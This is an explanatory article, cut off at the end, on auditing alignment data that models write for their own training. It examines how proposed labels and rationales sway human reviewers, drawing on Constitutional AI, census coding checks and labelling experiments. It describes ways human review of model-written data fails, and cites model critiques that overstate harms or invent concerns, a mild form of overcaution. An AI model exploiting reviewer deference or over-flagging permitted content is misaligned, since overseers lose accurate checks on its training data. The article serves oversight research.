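# How a model's labels, rationales and critiques influence the people who audit its alignment data

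## What does it mean to audit data a model wrote for its own training?

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude learns its general abilities from a very large body of text. It learns how to behave, including which requests to refuse, from a much smaller set of examples called alignment data. For some years, people supplied most of the judgments in that data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those marks, then use its scores to train the main model. The method typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons.

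Self-generated alignment data is any training example, preference label or critique that a model writes and that developers use to shape the values or behavior of that model or its successor. Models now do much of the work of producing alignment data. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document describing the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations and answers and to rank possible answers, and Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions.

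In an audit, human reviewers check a sample of the data a model wrote for its own training. The data often comes with the model's verdict attached, so when reviewers approve it, it is unclear whether they judged it independently or followed the model's verdict. Most of the evidence on this comes from annotation, fact-checking and medical studies, because few researchers have run experiments on audits of alignment data.

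### How a model comes to write the data

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline that several later methods follow. People write a short list of principles, and the model does the rest in four steps.

1. **Answer.** The developers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it a request designed to draw out bad behaviour. In one worked example a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose.
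2. **Critique.** A fixed instruction asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law.
3. **Revision.** A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the hacking. Critique and revision repeat, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The developers then train a fresh model on the revisions.
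4. **Preference label.** That new model writes two answers to each of a large set of requests. A "feedback model" receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options A and B. The probability it gives each option becomes the label, and these labels train the preference model.

Nobody reads all the data because there is too much of it. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 requests, of which a model had written 140,335. They sampled four critiques and four revisions per request, or more than 730,000 of each. They added 182,831 machine-made comparisons for harmlessness. People supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness and none for harmlessness.

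In one variant, the feedback model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. It usually picks a winner in that reasoning, then assigns nearly all the probability to that option. The researchers got better results when they forced these probabilities into a range of 40 to 60 per cent, so when a label follows written reasoning, its confidence is a poor guide to how much to trust it.

A person can read the critiques, compare a revision with the original, or check which of two answers the feedback model preferred. Current projects involve people at different stages. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated preference data, language models verified batches of answer pairs before human annotators worked on them. *SpecAlign* (2026), which trains models on synthetic data built from written rules, asked people in its evaluation whether they agreed with scores that a model judge had already given.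 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research agenda by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes a risk of such arrangements: a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, and the benefit of having a person involved could disappear.

### One item on a reviewer's screen

This section uses an invented example to define its terms. A user writes that a former flatmate owes them £600 and ignores their messages, and asks for something that will shame the flatmate into paying. The model writes a blunt message that gives the sum and the due date, calls the flatmate's silence dishonest, and warns that the user will go to the small claims court if no money arrives within fourteen days. Under the written guideline, reviewers must mark an answer "harmful" if it helps the user harm another person.

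The *proposed label* is the verdict the model attaches before human review, here "harmful". The *rationale* is the model's written explanation of why that label is right, in this case that the message sets out to humiliate its recipient. A *critique* describes what is wrong with the answer itself, for example that the word "dishonest" will cause distress and should be removed. The reviewer reads some or all of this and must approve the label or change it to "not harmful".

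If the people who wrote the guideline would call the message acceptable, a reviewer who approves the label "harmful" has made an *undercorrection* by letting a wrong label through. A reviewer who changes a correct label has made an *overcorrection*. Reviewers' *detection rate* is the share of wrong proposed labels that they flag.

All this describes *unblinded review*, in which the person sees some or all of the model's judgment before deciding. In *blind review*, the person sees only the request, the answer and the guideline.

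*DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of public comments on proposed US federal rules, includes both a blind check of a model's labels and a check in which the annotator could see them. The labels don't concern alignment, but the same procedures apply to alignment data. For labels on whether a final rule had borrowed wording from a comment, the researchers shuffled 70 cases and hid the model's answer. The annotator confirmed 80 per cent of the labels that claimed direct borrowing, but also found borrowed wording in most of the cases the model had labelled otherwise. For eleven other steps of the pipeline, the annotator saw the model's label and judged it correct in 97 of 102 decidable cases, about 95 per cent. The researchers state that this was not blind re-annotation. The difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of seeing the label, because the checks covered different labels whose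 relative difficulty is unknown. A reader given only the 95 per cent figure would still need to know which kind of check produced it.

### What independence requires

A review is independent when, given the item, the reviewer's verdict does not depend on what the model produced. In symbols, let *X* be the item, *M* the model's judgment with any rationale or critique, and *H* the human verdict. Independence means

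P(*H* | *X*, *M*) = P(*H* | *X*).

For any given item, the reviewer's answer should not depend on the model's. Suppose 100 reviewers judge the flatmate message without seeing the model's label, and 40 call it harmful. Another 100 see the same message with the proposed label "harmful". If about 40 of them call it harmful, the label has had no detectable effect on the overall verdict. If 60 do, the label has influenced some of them, whether through *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer suggested, or through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

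A reviewer can judge independently of a model and still agree with it almost every time. Both may mark bomb-making instructions as harmful because the text supports almost no other label. Independence also differs from accuracy. If a model's rationale points to a sentence the reviewer had skimmed past, the reviewer's verdict might become more accurate, but it would also be less independent. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the audit is meant to produce accurate verdicts or independent ones.

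Medicine has treated this as a routine question of study design. Reviewers use QUADAS-2, a checklist for bias in studies of diagnostic tests, to check whether researchers interpreted the reference standard, the result that decides who really has the disease, without knowing the result of the test under study. *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, a 2026 review of criteria for antiphospholipid syndrome (an autoimmune clotting disorder), rated one study at high risk of bias because the test result had informed its reference judgment, and four more as unclear because they did not report blinding. *Less is more*, a review of tests for leaks after rectal cancer surgery, also accepted a clinical outcome, something that happened to the patient, as the reference standard in place of a blinded reading. Auditors of alignment labels rarely have such an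 outcome to use. No later event reveals whether the flatmate message was "harmful", so the human verdict is the whole reference standard.

### Repairing labels and estimating errors

People audit this data for two purposes, and the same audit may serve one well and the other badly. The first purpose is to find wrong labels and correct them before training. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, built a system that estimates, for each pair of answers, the probability that a person would share the model judge's preference. It uses the estimate to decide whether to trust the label, reverse it or send the pair to a human. Unlike earlier methods, it does not begin with a fixed set of labels assumed to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues warn that if such a set comes from the judge under audit, the procedure may preserve and amplify the judge's bias.

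The second purpose is to estimate how often the model is wrong across the whole dataset, including the labels no person will ever read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem of estimating a population average from model judgments on every item and human judgments on a few.

When reviewers audit labels in order to repair them, they check more of the items most likely to be wrong, so the error rate among the checked items overstates the rate in the whole dataset. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 labels and has low confidence in 1,000 of them. If 30 per cent of the low-confidence labels and 2 per cent of the rest are wrong, there are 480 errors, a true rate of 4.8 per cent. Reviewers who check half of the low-confidence labels and a tenth of the rest will find, on average, 150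 errors in the first group and 18 in the second. That is 168 errors in 1,400 labels, which gives an error rate of 12 per cent if it is reported without correcting for the uneven sampling.

Weighting each checked item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the estimate. Errors from the unsure group count twice and errors from the rest count ten times, which gives 300 plus 180, the correct total of 480. Gao and colleagues start from this weighting, require that every item have some chance of review, and use the model's verdicts on the unchecked items to make the estimate more precise. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate the average with an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

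In this mathematics, each item has a human label drawn from a distribution that depends on the item, and the audit reveals that label without changing it. The model's output may influence which items people label. But if reviewers see that output, it may also influence the labels they give, and the average then measures what people approve after seeing the model's output. Weighting cannot correct for this influence because it adjusts only for how the items were chosen.

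### Slips and differences of interpretation

A label can be wrong in two different ways. A *slip* is a misread fact. Suppose the rationale for the flatmate item stated that the message threatens to contact the flatmate's employer. The message mentions only the small claims court, so anyone who rereads it can catch the error. A *difference of interpretation* arises when the model has the facts right but reads the guideline differently from the people who wrote it. If they meant "harm" to cover injury, crime and serious abuse, and the model also counts embarrassment, then the label is wrong under their definition, but rereading the message won't reveal the error.

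Bai and colleagues found that the model-written critiques in samples they read "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. In one published example, about stealing from a grocery shop, the model calls theft "unethical and illegal" in its second revision. In the third critique, it says the assistant should point out that theft is illegal, which the revision had already done. In the fourth, it says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nobody in the exchange had mentioned a child, and the final revision drops the point about the law. The fourth critique is harder to classify as a mistake because one of the sixteen principles concerns suitability for children, but the model seems to have stretched that principle to cover a reader it had no reason to assume.

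*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model interprets its rules when it writes critiques and preference labels, much as judges interpret the statutes they apply. Under a rule to "minimize harm", a model may count only physical harm or may include emotional and reputational harm, and it may switch between the two unpredictably. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 runs a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics during a lockdown. It shuts a couple inside to protect them from a virus, then later releases them because it judges that further confinement would do more harm than good.

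One measurement suggests that such differences are not rare, though it is hard to say how common they are. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge the same 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Any two of the judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the responses. The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles and a minority to oversight and error. In one case, o3 flagged a response for lacking a financial disclaimer, although the response was framed as educational. The disagreements do not show which judge strayed from what OpenAI meant, but two judges who give different answers to a yes-or-no question cannot both match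 the intended reading.

The two faults need different repairs. A reviewer can fix a slip on the spot by pointing to the text. A difference of interpretation may recur on every item that involves the same word, so changing the guideline may be the better fix. He and colleagues made a panel of model judges more consistent on 5,000 real scenarios by rewriting ambiguous rules and, separately, by instructing the judges how to interpret them. Differences of interpretation are also harder to check. A reviewer can check a false claim about the employer against the message, but can compare a broad reading of "harmful" only with their own understanding of the word, which they may not have settled on before seeing the model's label.

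## Why do people settle on an answer they have been shown?

A reviewer who finds the flatmate message already marked "harmful" might approve the label for several reasons. The label may have drawn their attention to the harsh parts of the message. They may trust the model, or may feel that rereading the guideline isn't worth the time. Researchers have built theories around all of these possibilities, and the theories differ on what would make the reviewer more careful.

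Some of the oldest evidence comes from national statistics offices, which have long employed clerks to check other clerks' work. Some of these offices measured how many mistakes the checks missed.

### Clerks who check other clerks

Clerks called coders convert the written answers on census forms and death certificates into numbers from a standard list, so that a computer can count them. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes two ways to check their work. In *dependent verification*, a second clerk sees the first clerk's code and either leaves it or changes it. This is unblinded review, except that the first answer comes from a person instead of a model. In *independent verification*, one or more other clerks code the same item without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote decides the final one.

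In 1967 Statistics Sweden tested the dependent method on forms from the 1965 census. Three skilled coders separately coded a sample, and their majority code was treated as correct. Each person's relationship to the head of the household was easy to code. The first coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and 9 remained after verification, a reduction of 53 per cent. Industry, which needed a three-digit code, was much harder. The first coders had made 80 errors in 548 cases, and 53 remained, a reduction of 34 per cent. Lyberg warns that the test probably made the method look worse than it was, since a code could count as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had also chosen it. Still, the office's rule of thumb was that half of all wrong codes remain after a dependent check.

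*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) reports a larger test at the US National Center for Health Statistics, which processed almost two million death records a year. New verifiers checked 8,973 death certificates that the office had already coded, and they could see the original codes. An expert also coded each certificate without seeing anyone else's work. Judged against the experts' codes, with a correction for the experts' own mistakes, the original coders had made 1,180 errors. The verifiers caught 811 of these (69 per cent) and marked 357 correct codes as wrong.

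The verifiers missed almost a third of the errors, but they also raised nearly as many false alarms. As a result, they reported 1,168 errors in all, a rate of 4.24 per cent, when the true rate was 4.27. Anyone who saw only these two rates would have thought the check nearly perfect.

The 69 per cent figure probably makes verifiers look better than they were in ordinary work. Those in the new test knew that they were part of a special project and that someone would review their decisions, whereas hardly anyone reviewed a verifier's ordinary work. The office also paid cash awards for above-average output, and agreeing was faster because a verifier had to retype a record only if she changed it. In the earlier studies that Harris and French cite, dependent verifiers missed between 30 and 70 per cent of errors, depending on how hard the coding was, and raised very few false alarms. The office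 found an error rate of 2.5 per cent in its 1973 records using dependent verification, and 3.2 per cent in its 1974 records using independent verification, with nearly the same staff and instructions.

In the study's most direct comparison, Harris and French randomly assigned two of their six experts to each batch of certificates. One could see the codes of two colleagues and the other could see none, and every expert worked in both roles on different batches. After correction for the experts' own mistakes, the original coders' estimated error rate was 3.60 per cent when the experts saw the earlier codes and 4.27 per cent when they did not. The experts, who were among the best coders in the office, therefore found about a sixth fewer errors when they had seen other people's answers.

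A more charitable explanation for that gap is that an expert who sees a colleague's code may realise that the certificate supports more than one answer, and may rightly decline to call the code an error. Harris and French doubted this because the experts could list several acceptable answers and did so about equally often in both roles (394 times when they had seen other codes and 404 times when they had not). The experts who saw earlier work also appeared to make fewer mistakes, 0.56 per cent against 1.26 per cent. But the scoring favoured them, because disputes between two experts were settled in favour of the one most of the other coders agreed with, and one expert had already seen two of those coders' answers.

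Independent verification also has faults. The office's usual system, in which three people coded each sampled certificate separately, produced an estimated error rate of 3.75 per cent, also below the true figure. When two coders outvoted a third, the independent expert agreed with the majority in about 80 per cent of cases and with the outvoted coder in 23 per cent. These figures overlap because she sometimes accepted both answers. The method is also slower and more expensive. Sweden saved money in its 1970 census by bringing in a third coder only when the first two disagreed. Even so, according to Lyberg, Statistics Sweden had more or less replaced dependent checks with independent ones by 1986.

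The problem persisted in newer surveys. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which coders who checked existing codes missed at least half of the errors. It also covers listers, field workers who record every home in an area so that a survey can draw its sample. Listers who started from an incomplete list added only 81 per cent of the missing homes. In a related experiment, described in *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, listers tended not to add missing homes or delete entries that didn't belong on the list. Deciding whether a building is a home usually takes less judgment than deciding whether a message is harmful, so difficulty alone can't explain why people keep an existing answer.

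Lyberg and colleagues proposed four principles to explain such results. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to AI suggestions and partly tests them in an experiment on proposed labels. First, people try to save mental effort, so they accept an answer without working through the item. Second, they use shortcuts, such as judging a whole batch by its first few items. Third, liking a source or thinking it competent can override their reasoning about a particular answer. Fourth, they expect a system to follow some logic, so when an answer looks odd they may assume there is a reason for it. The first principle resembles an economic theory of effort, and the second and third overlap with psychological theories of anchoring and automation bias.

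### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. The number plainly had no connection with the United Nations, and offering people money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

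Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they were shown, move towards a more plausible answer, and stop too soon. In the 1990s the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that the cause is selective recall. To decide whether the true figure is above or below 65, people first consider whether it might be about 65, and facts that fit that possibility come to mind. When they make their own estimate, those facts are the easiest to remember.

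If people adjust too little from a suggested answer, more time and effort should help, because they would keep moving away from it. If the cause is selective recall, a reviewer can think hard and still go wrong, because most of the facts that come to mind favour the suggestion. Asking for reasons why the suggestion might be false should then help more. Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who showed that people anchor more on AI suggestions when they have little time to decide. That fits the first account well, though a hurried person also has less time to recall facts against the suggestion.

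For alignment data, insufficient adjustment makes most sense as an explanation of how scores influence reviewers. A reviewer who sees that a model gave an answer 8 out of 10 for harm might move down to 6, when without the score they would have said 4. A reviewer can't adjust gradually between "harmful" and "not harmful", but selective recall can explain the influence of both labels and scores. Once a reviewer has considered that the flatmate message might be harmful, the word "dishonest" stands out, and it's easier to forget that the message concerns a real debt and threatens only a lawful remedy.

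Under both accounts, the source of the answer matters little. A number from a random wheel shifted people's estimates, so anchoring could affect even a reviewer who knows that the model is poor.

### Automation bias

Trust matters more in theories of automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. The bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other evidence (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

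A reviewer who approves a wrong "harmful" label makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are easier to miss in an audit. If a critique lists two faults in an answer but leaves out a more serious third, a reviewer who checks only the listed faults makes this kind of error. The listers made similar errors of both kinds when they worked from a list of homes, failing to add missing homes and keeping entries that should have been removed.

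Romeo and Conti summarise two earlier systematic reviews of who makes such errors and when. Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that experience and confidence in one's own decision reduce reliance on the machine, while complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure increase it. The most important factor, in their view, was a person's general readiness to trust. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found the bias even when people had only one task to do, which suggests that multitasking alone does not explain it. They put more weight on how hard it is to verify that the machine is right.

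Romeo and Conti trace part of the bias to limits on attention and memory, and part to the way people make decisions, including a general tendency to save effort. A lighter workload should help with the first part, because an overloaded reviewer may never look at the evidence that contradicts the label. It may help less when a reviewer has time to check the evidence but prefers to save the effort.

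### When checking is worth the effort

The cost-benefit account treats this reluctance as a choice. In its simplest form, a person checks an answer when

*p* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *b* is what the person gains by catching a mistake, and *c* is the effort of checking. If someone accepts a wrong answer, the theory looks first at the work and the reward, and only then at flaws in the person's reasoning.

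Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes, in experiments summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). Online workers were shown an AI's proposed exit from an easy, medium or hard maze and had to find the correct one. Some workers saw no explanation, while others saw turn-by-turn directions or a picture of the maze with the AI's route highlighted. In the simplest version, the highlight changed from red to blue where the route hit a wall.

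Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. The highlights did reduce it, especially in the two-colour version and on the hardest mazes, because a worker could see at a glance that the route went through a wall. On easy mazes no explanation made a difference, because people could find the exit themselves. In another experiment, workers could solve mazes alone for a set payment or take less money and have the AI's help. They valued the help more when the mazes were harder, and valued a simple explanation more than a complicated one, which suggests that people weigh effort against money.

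A reviewer of alignment labels rarely has something as clear as a wall to look for. For a slip such as a misquotation, *c* is small. But checking for a difference of interpretation takes about as much thought as labelling the message from scratch, so the account predicts that people will skip that check more often.

The evidence on rewards is less consistent. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that workers solving mazes relied less on wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for finding the correct exit. But Beck and colleagues found that bonuses had no consistent effect on how people corrected AI suggestions, and money didn't reduce anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment either. This may be because rewards can persuade people to check an answer but do little about a bias that affects them while they check. The maze workers could also turn extra effort into a right answer unusually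 quickly.

### Why rare errors get less attention

If a model makes fewer mistakes, *p* falls and people have less reason to check its answers. Lyell and Coiera found that higher accuracy can also reinforce people's trust in a machine, so that they examine its output less critically.

As an AI system becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep its human overseers attentive rises sharply, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The Initiative calls this a "human-AI contracting paradox."

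An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading a label carefully at 20p, and the employer can't tell who reads carefully. The employer pays a fee for each label, but withholds it if the reviewer approves a label that is later found to be wrong. A reviewer who approves everything unread loses the fee only on the wrong labels. The fee has to exceed £2 to make careful reading worthwhile if 10 per cent of labels are wrong, and £20 if 1 per cent are. These figures assume that every mistake is found, which is rarely true of alignment labels.

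Bastani and Cachon argue that an employer in this position might rationally delay adopting a better system, do without human oversight and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. They add that the employer has a cheaper option when a system is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people can then concentrate their effort on the items where *p* is high.

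Data can get cleaner even when reviewers are less vigilant. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong and reviewers catch 70 of the errors, leaving 30. A better model gets 10 of the 1,000 wrong, and its bored reviewers catch only 2, leaving 8. But a developer who used those reviewers' findings to estimate the better model's error rate would put it at 0.2 per cent, when the true rate was 1 per cent.

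### When people reject the machine instead

People sometimes distrust a machine's answers and prefer a human's, a tendency called *algorithm aversion* that can make their decisions less accurate. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. Romeo and Conti likewise report that failures, especially the first, can badly damage trust. In an audit, aversion would lead people to overcorrect.

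Whether people over-rely on a machine or distrust it seems to depend a good deal on the order in which they see its successes and failures. According to the research that Beck and colleagues review, automation bias is stronger when an algorithm has already performed well, and people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. Seeing mistakes makes people distrust the system, although this distrust can fade with experience. The difficulty of the task and people's knowledge of AI also affect which tendency dominates.

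Romeo and Conti describe research by Lu and Yin (2021) on people who are very sure of their own judgment and know little about how AI works. Such a person may rely too much on a model that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them. A reviewer who already thinks of embarrassment as harm would then accept a model's broad reading of "harmful" with little thought, and might dismiss a narrower reading that matched the guideline's intended meaning.

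Aversion also depends on noticing that the machine was wrong. A reviewer who catches a slip has good reason to be suspicious of later labels. A difference of interpretation is harder to notice, so it is less likely to make the reviewer suspicious. If the experiments on visible errors carry over to alignment data, reviewers may become too suspicious of models that misquote and stay too trusting of models that quote accurately but misread the rules.

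## How far do proposed labels move human labels?

Theories of anchoring, trust and effort all predict that a proposed label will influence a reviewer, but not by how much. The simplest experiments that measure the effect show people a model's answer with no argument for it, which separates the label's influence from that of a persuasive explanation. Their material includes remarks about vaccines, comments on house prices and English grammar, so the effect sizes may not carry over to alignment data.

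### Themes in community conversations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tests what happens when people labelling quotes receive a model's suggestions. The 200 quotes come from 28 small group discussions that New York City's health department and its partners held in 2022 about vaccines and the help people had found during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers then drew up 20 labels for the themes that interested them, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus". A quote can reasonably carry several labels or none. When crowdworkers labelled a trial set alone, their agreement was low to medium, so the task is closer to judging whether a message is "harmful" than to checking a date.

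Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 crowdworkers, according to the full text of their paper (the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350). Each worker labelled about 20 quotes and saw only one version of the screen. The control group saw the quote alone. A second group also saw the words "Suggested tags:" and a list of labels chosen by GPT-4. A third saw the same list under the heading "Suggested tags from AI:", and a fourth saw a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. Five workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

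Schroeder and colleagues then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers had also applied. They repeated the calculation with stricter rules that required four or all five workers to choose a label.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
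| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Under the usual majority rule, the suggestions moved the workers' labels between two thirds and four fifths of the way to complete agreement with GPT-4's. It made little difference whether workers knew the suggestions came from an AI, since the overlap was at least 81 per cent in every version. The highlighted form produced the most unanimous agreement. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, had a smaller effect, with an overlap of 65 per cent under the majority rule.

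The change in people's labels also made the models look much better. Researchers often grade a model with an *F1 score*, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that people also applied, and *recall* is the share of people's labels that the model also applied. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose GPT-4 labels 40 quotes "Mistrust or Skepticism", the human majority labels 20, and 15 quotes get the label from both. Precision is 15/40, or .375, and recall is 15/20, or .75. F1 is then .50, where 1 would be a perfect match.

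GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was .47 when measured against the control group's majority labels and .79 when measured against the majority labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 in the same way.

The increase varied a good deal between labels. Unaided workers already agreed fairly well with GPT-4 about "Discussion of post-pandemic future", and the score for that label stayed at .81. For "Health Education & Support", which covers what community organisations do, the score rose from .20 to .76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have interpreted this label differently from the crowd, and that workers who saw its suggestions moved towards its interpretation. If this happened in an alignment audit, reviewers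 would be adopting the model's interpretation of a label in place of their own.

Such changes can alter what a dataset appears to show. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccine decisions, appearing on 4 of the 200 quotes. In the labels from workers who saw GPT-4's list, it appeared on 19, as many as "Getting back to normal". An analyst would draw different conclusions about these New Yorkers from the two sets of labels, although people had approved every label in both. A developer who used reviewed labels to count how often a model's answers were harmful could run into the same problem.

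Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, which is evidence against the idea that they accepted the labels simply to finish sooner. The suggestions themselves may not have slowed them down, because some of the extra time probably went on a question that only the assisted workers had to answer, about whether the suggestions were helpful and accurate.

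The assisted workers on the New York quotes also felt more confident in their answers, and thought they understood both the task and the community better. An auditor who asked workers how sure they were would therefore have heard the most confidence from those whose labels the model had influenced. Schroeder and colleagues had mixed two test questions into each worker's batch, which workers failed 11.6 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. Nearly everyone had agreed on these questions in the trial, so they could identify inattentive workers but not those who judged a disputed label badly.

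### Errors planted in emissions tables

Beck and colleagues chose a task with right answers, which experts had already established. They gave 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, listed by year and "scope". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and workers had to decide whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using an AI, so that they could control the number and type of errors. They modeled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project.

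Each worker judged ten tables, and only the last seven counted towards the results. In those seven, four statements were wrong and three were right. Workers judged about two thirds of them correctly, not much better than the 57 per cent they would have scored by rejecting every statement.

Their success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of errors in which the value came from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31 per cent of errors in which a number didn't meet the definition of what should count, such as a requirement that the figure cover the whole company. The definitions were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen.

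This pattern fits the distinction between slips and differences of interpretation, but not exactly. Beck and colleagues' rules had settled answers, while the meaning of "harm" in an alignment guideline may not be settled. Differences of interpretation could therefore be even harder to catch in alignment data, although the experiment did not test this.

The workers' failure to catch 69 per cent of definition errors can't all be attributed to anchoring, because every worker saw a suggestion. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they were unable to include a comparison group that worked without them. If 60 per cent of people working alone would have chosen the same wrong number, the suggestion would account for only 9 of the 69 percentage points. If only 20 per cent would have chosen it, the suggestion would account for 49.

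Another result suggests that the difficulty of the rules mattered a great deal. The statement about BlackBerry's emissions was correct, but to recognise this, workers had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions either from their electricity contracts or from the average emissions of the local grid. Only 21 per cent of workers accepted the statement, even though anchoring would have pulled them towards accepting it. The 31 per cent figure also seems to rest largely on one table, from the airline JetBlue, and might have been quite different with another example.

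#### What changed the workers' decisions

Beck and colleagues also required half of the emissions workers to type in the right value whenever they called a statement wrong, while the other half only had to reject it. The workers who had to supply a value missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct statements. The verifiers who checked death certificates had faced a similar difference in effort, since they retyped a record only if they changed it.

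The requirement's effect on accuracy is less clear. In the raw figures, accuracy was 68 per cent among workers who had to type a correction and 66 per cent among the others, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. In both analyses, workers flagged fewer statements when flagging took more work.

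Accuracy is also a poor guide for an auditor who wants to find errors. Most labels in a good dataset are right, so reviewers often become more accurate when they reject fewer labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed labels are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70 of them and wrongly reject 90 good labels make 120 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 60 and wrongly reject 45 make only 85 mistakes, but they leave ten more errors in the data.

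The first three statements each worker saw were either all right or all wrong, and didn't count towards the results. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how the two groups judged the remaining seven tables, although a lasting first impression should have made workers who began with three errors more suspicious. This fits poorly with the earlier research in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more. Workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three tables couldn't change, or they may have judged each statement afresh. The experiment was too short to show how a reviewer's trust develops over weeks of work.

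Half of the workers could earn a 75p bonus on top of their £1.95 fee by being among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus had no consistent effect. The researchers thought that it might have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that workers might already have been doing their best, though a larger bonus would not help workers who didn't understand a rule.

Workers' attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of how well they did. A week before the task, the researchers surveyed a sample of US adults about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them later checked the tables. Those with less favourable views were more accurate and missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct statements. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained in the regression, but researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of the sceptics may explain their results. Workers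 who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the more favourable half of those who had. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who are likely to hold positive views of AI, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems. The same could apply to a developer's staff when they audit alignment data.

Workers spent about as long on incorrect statements (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so an auditor couldn't have located errors by looking at where workers hesitated. In the regression, workers who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but rejected more correct statements. The raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

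### The same annotators with and without labels

Schroeder and colleagues compared different groups of workers, and some of the variation between any two groups comes from who is in them. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* by using the same annotators twice. Their annotators read social media comments about the housing market and labelled how concerned the writers were, what they thought affected prices, and what they said would make matters better or worse. The annotators worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's proposed labels in the second.

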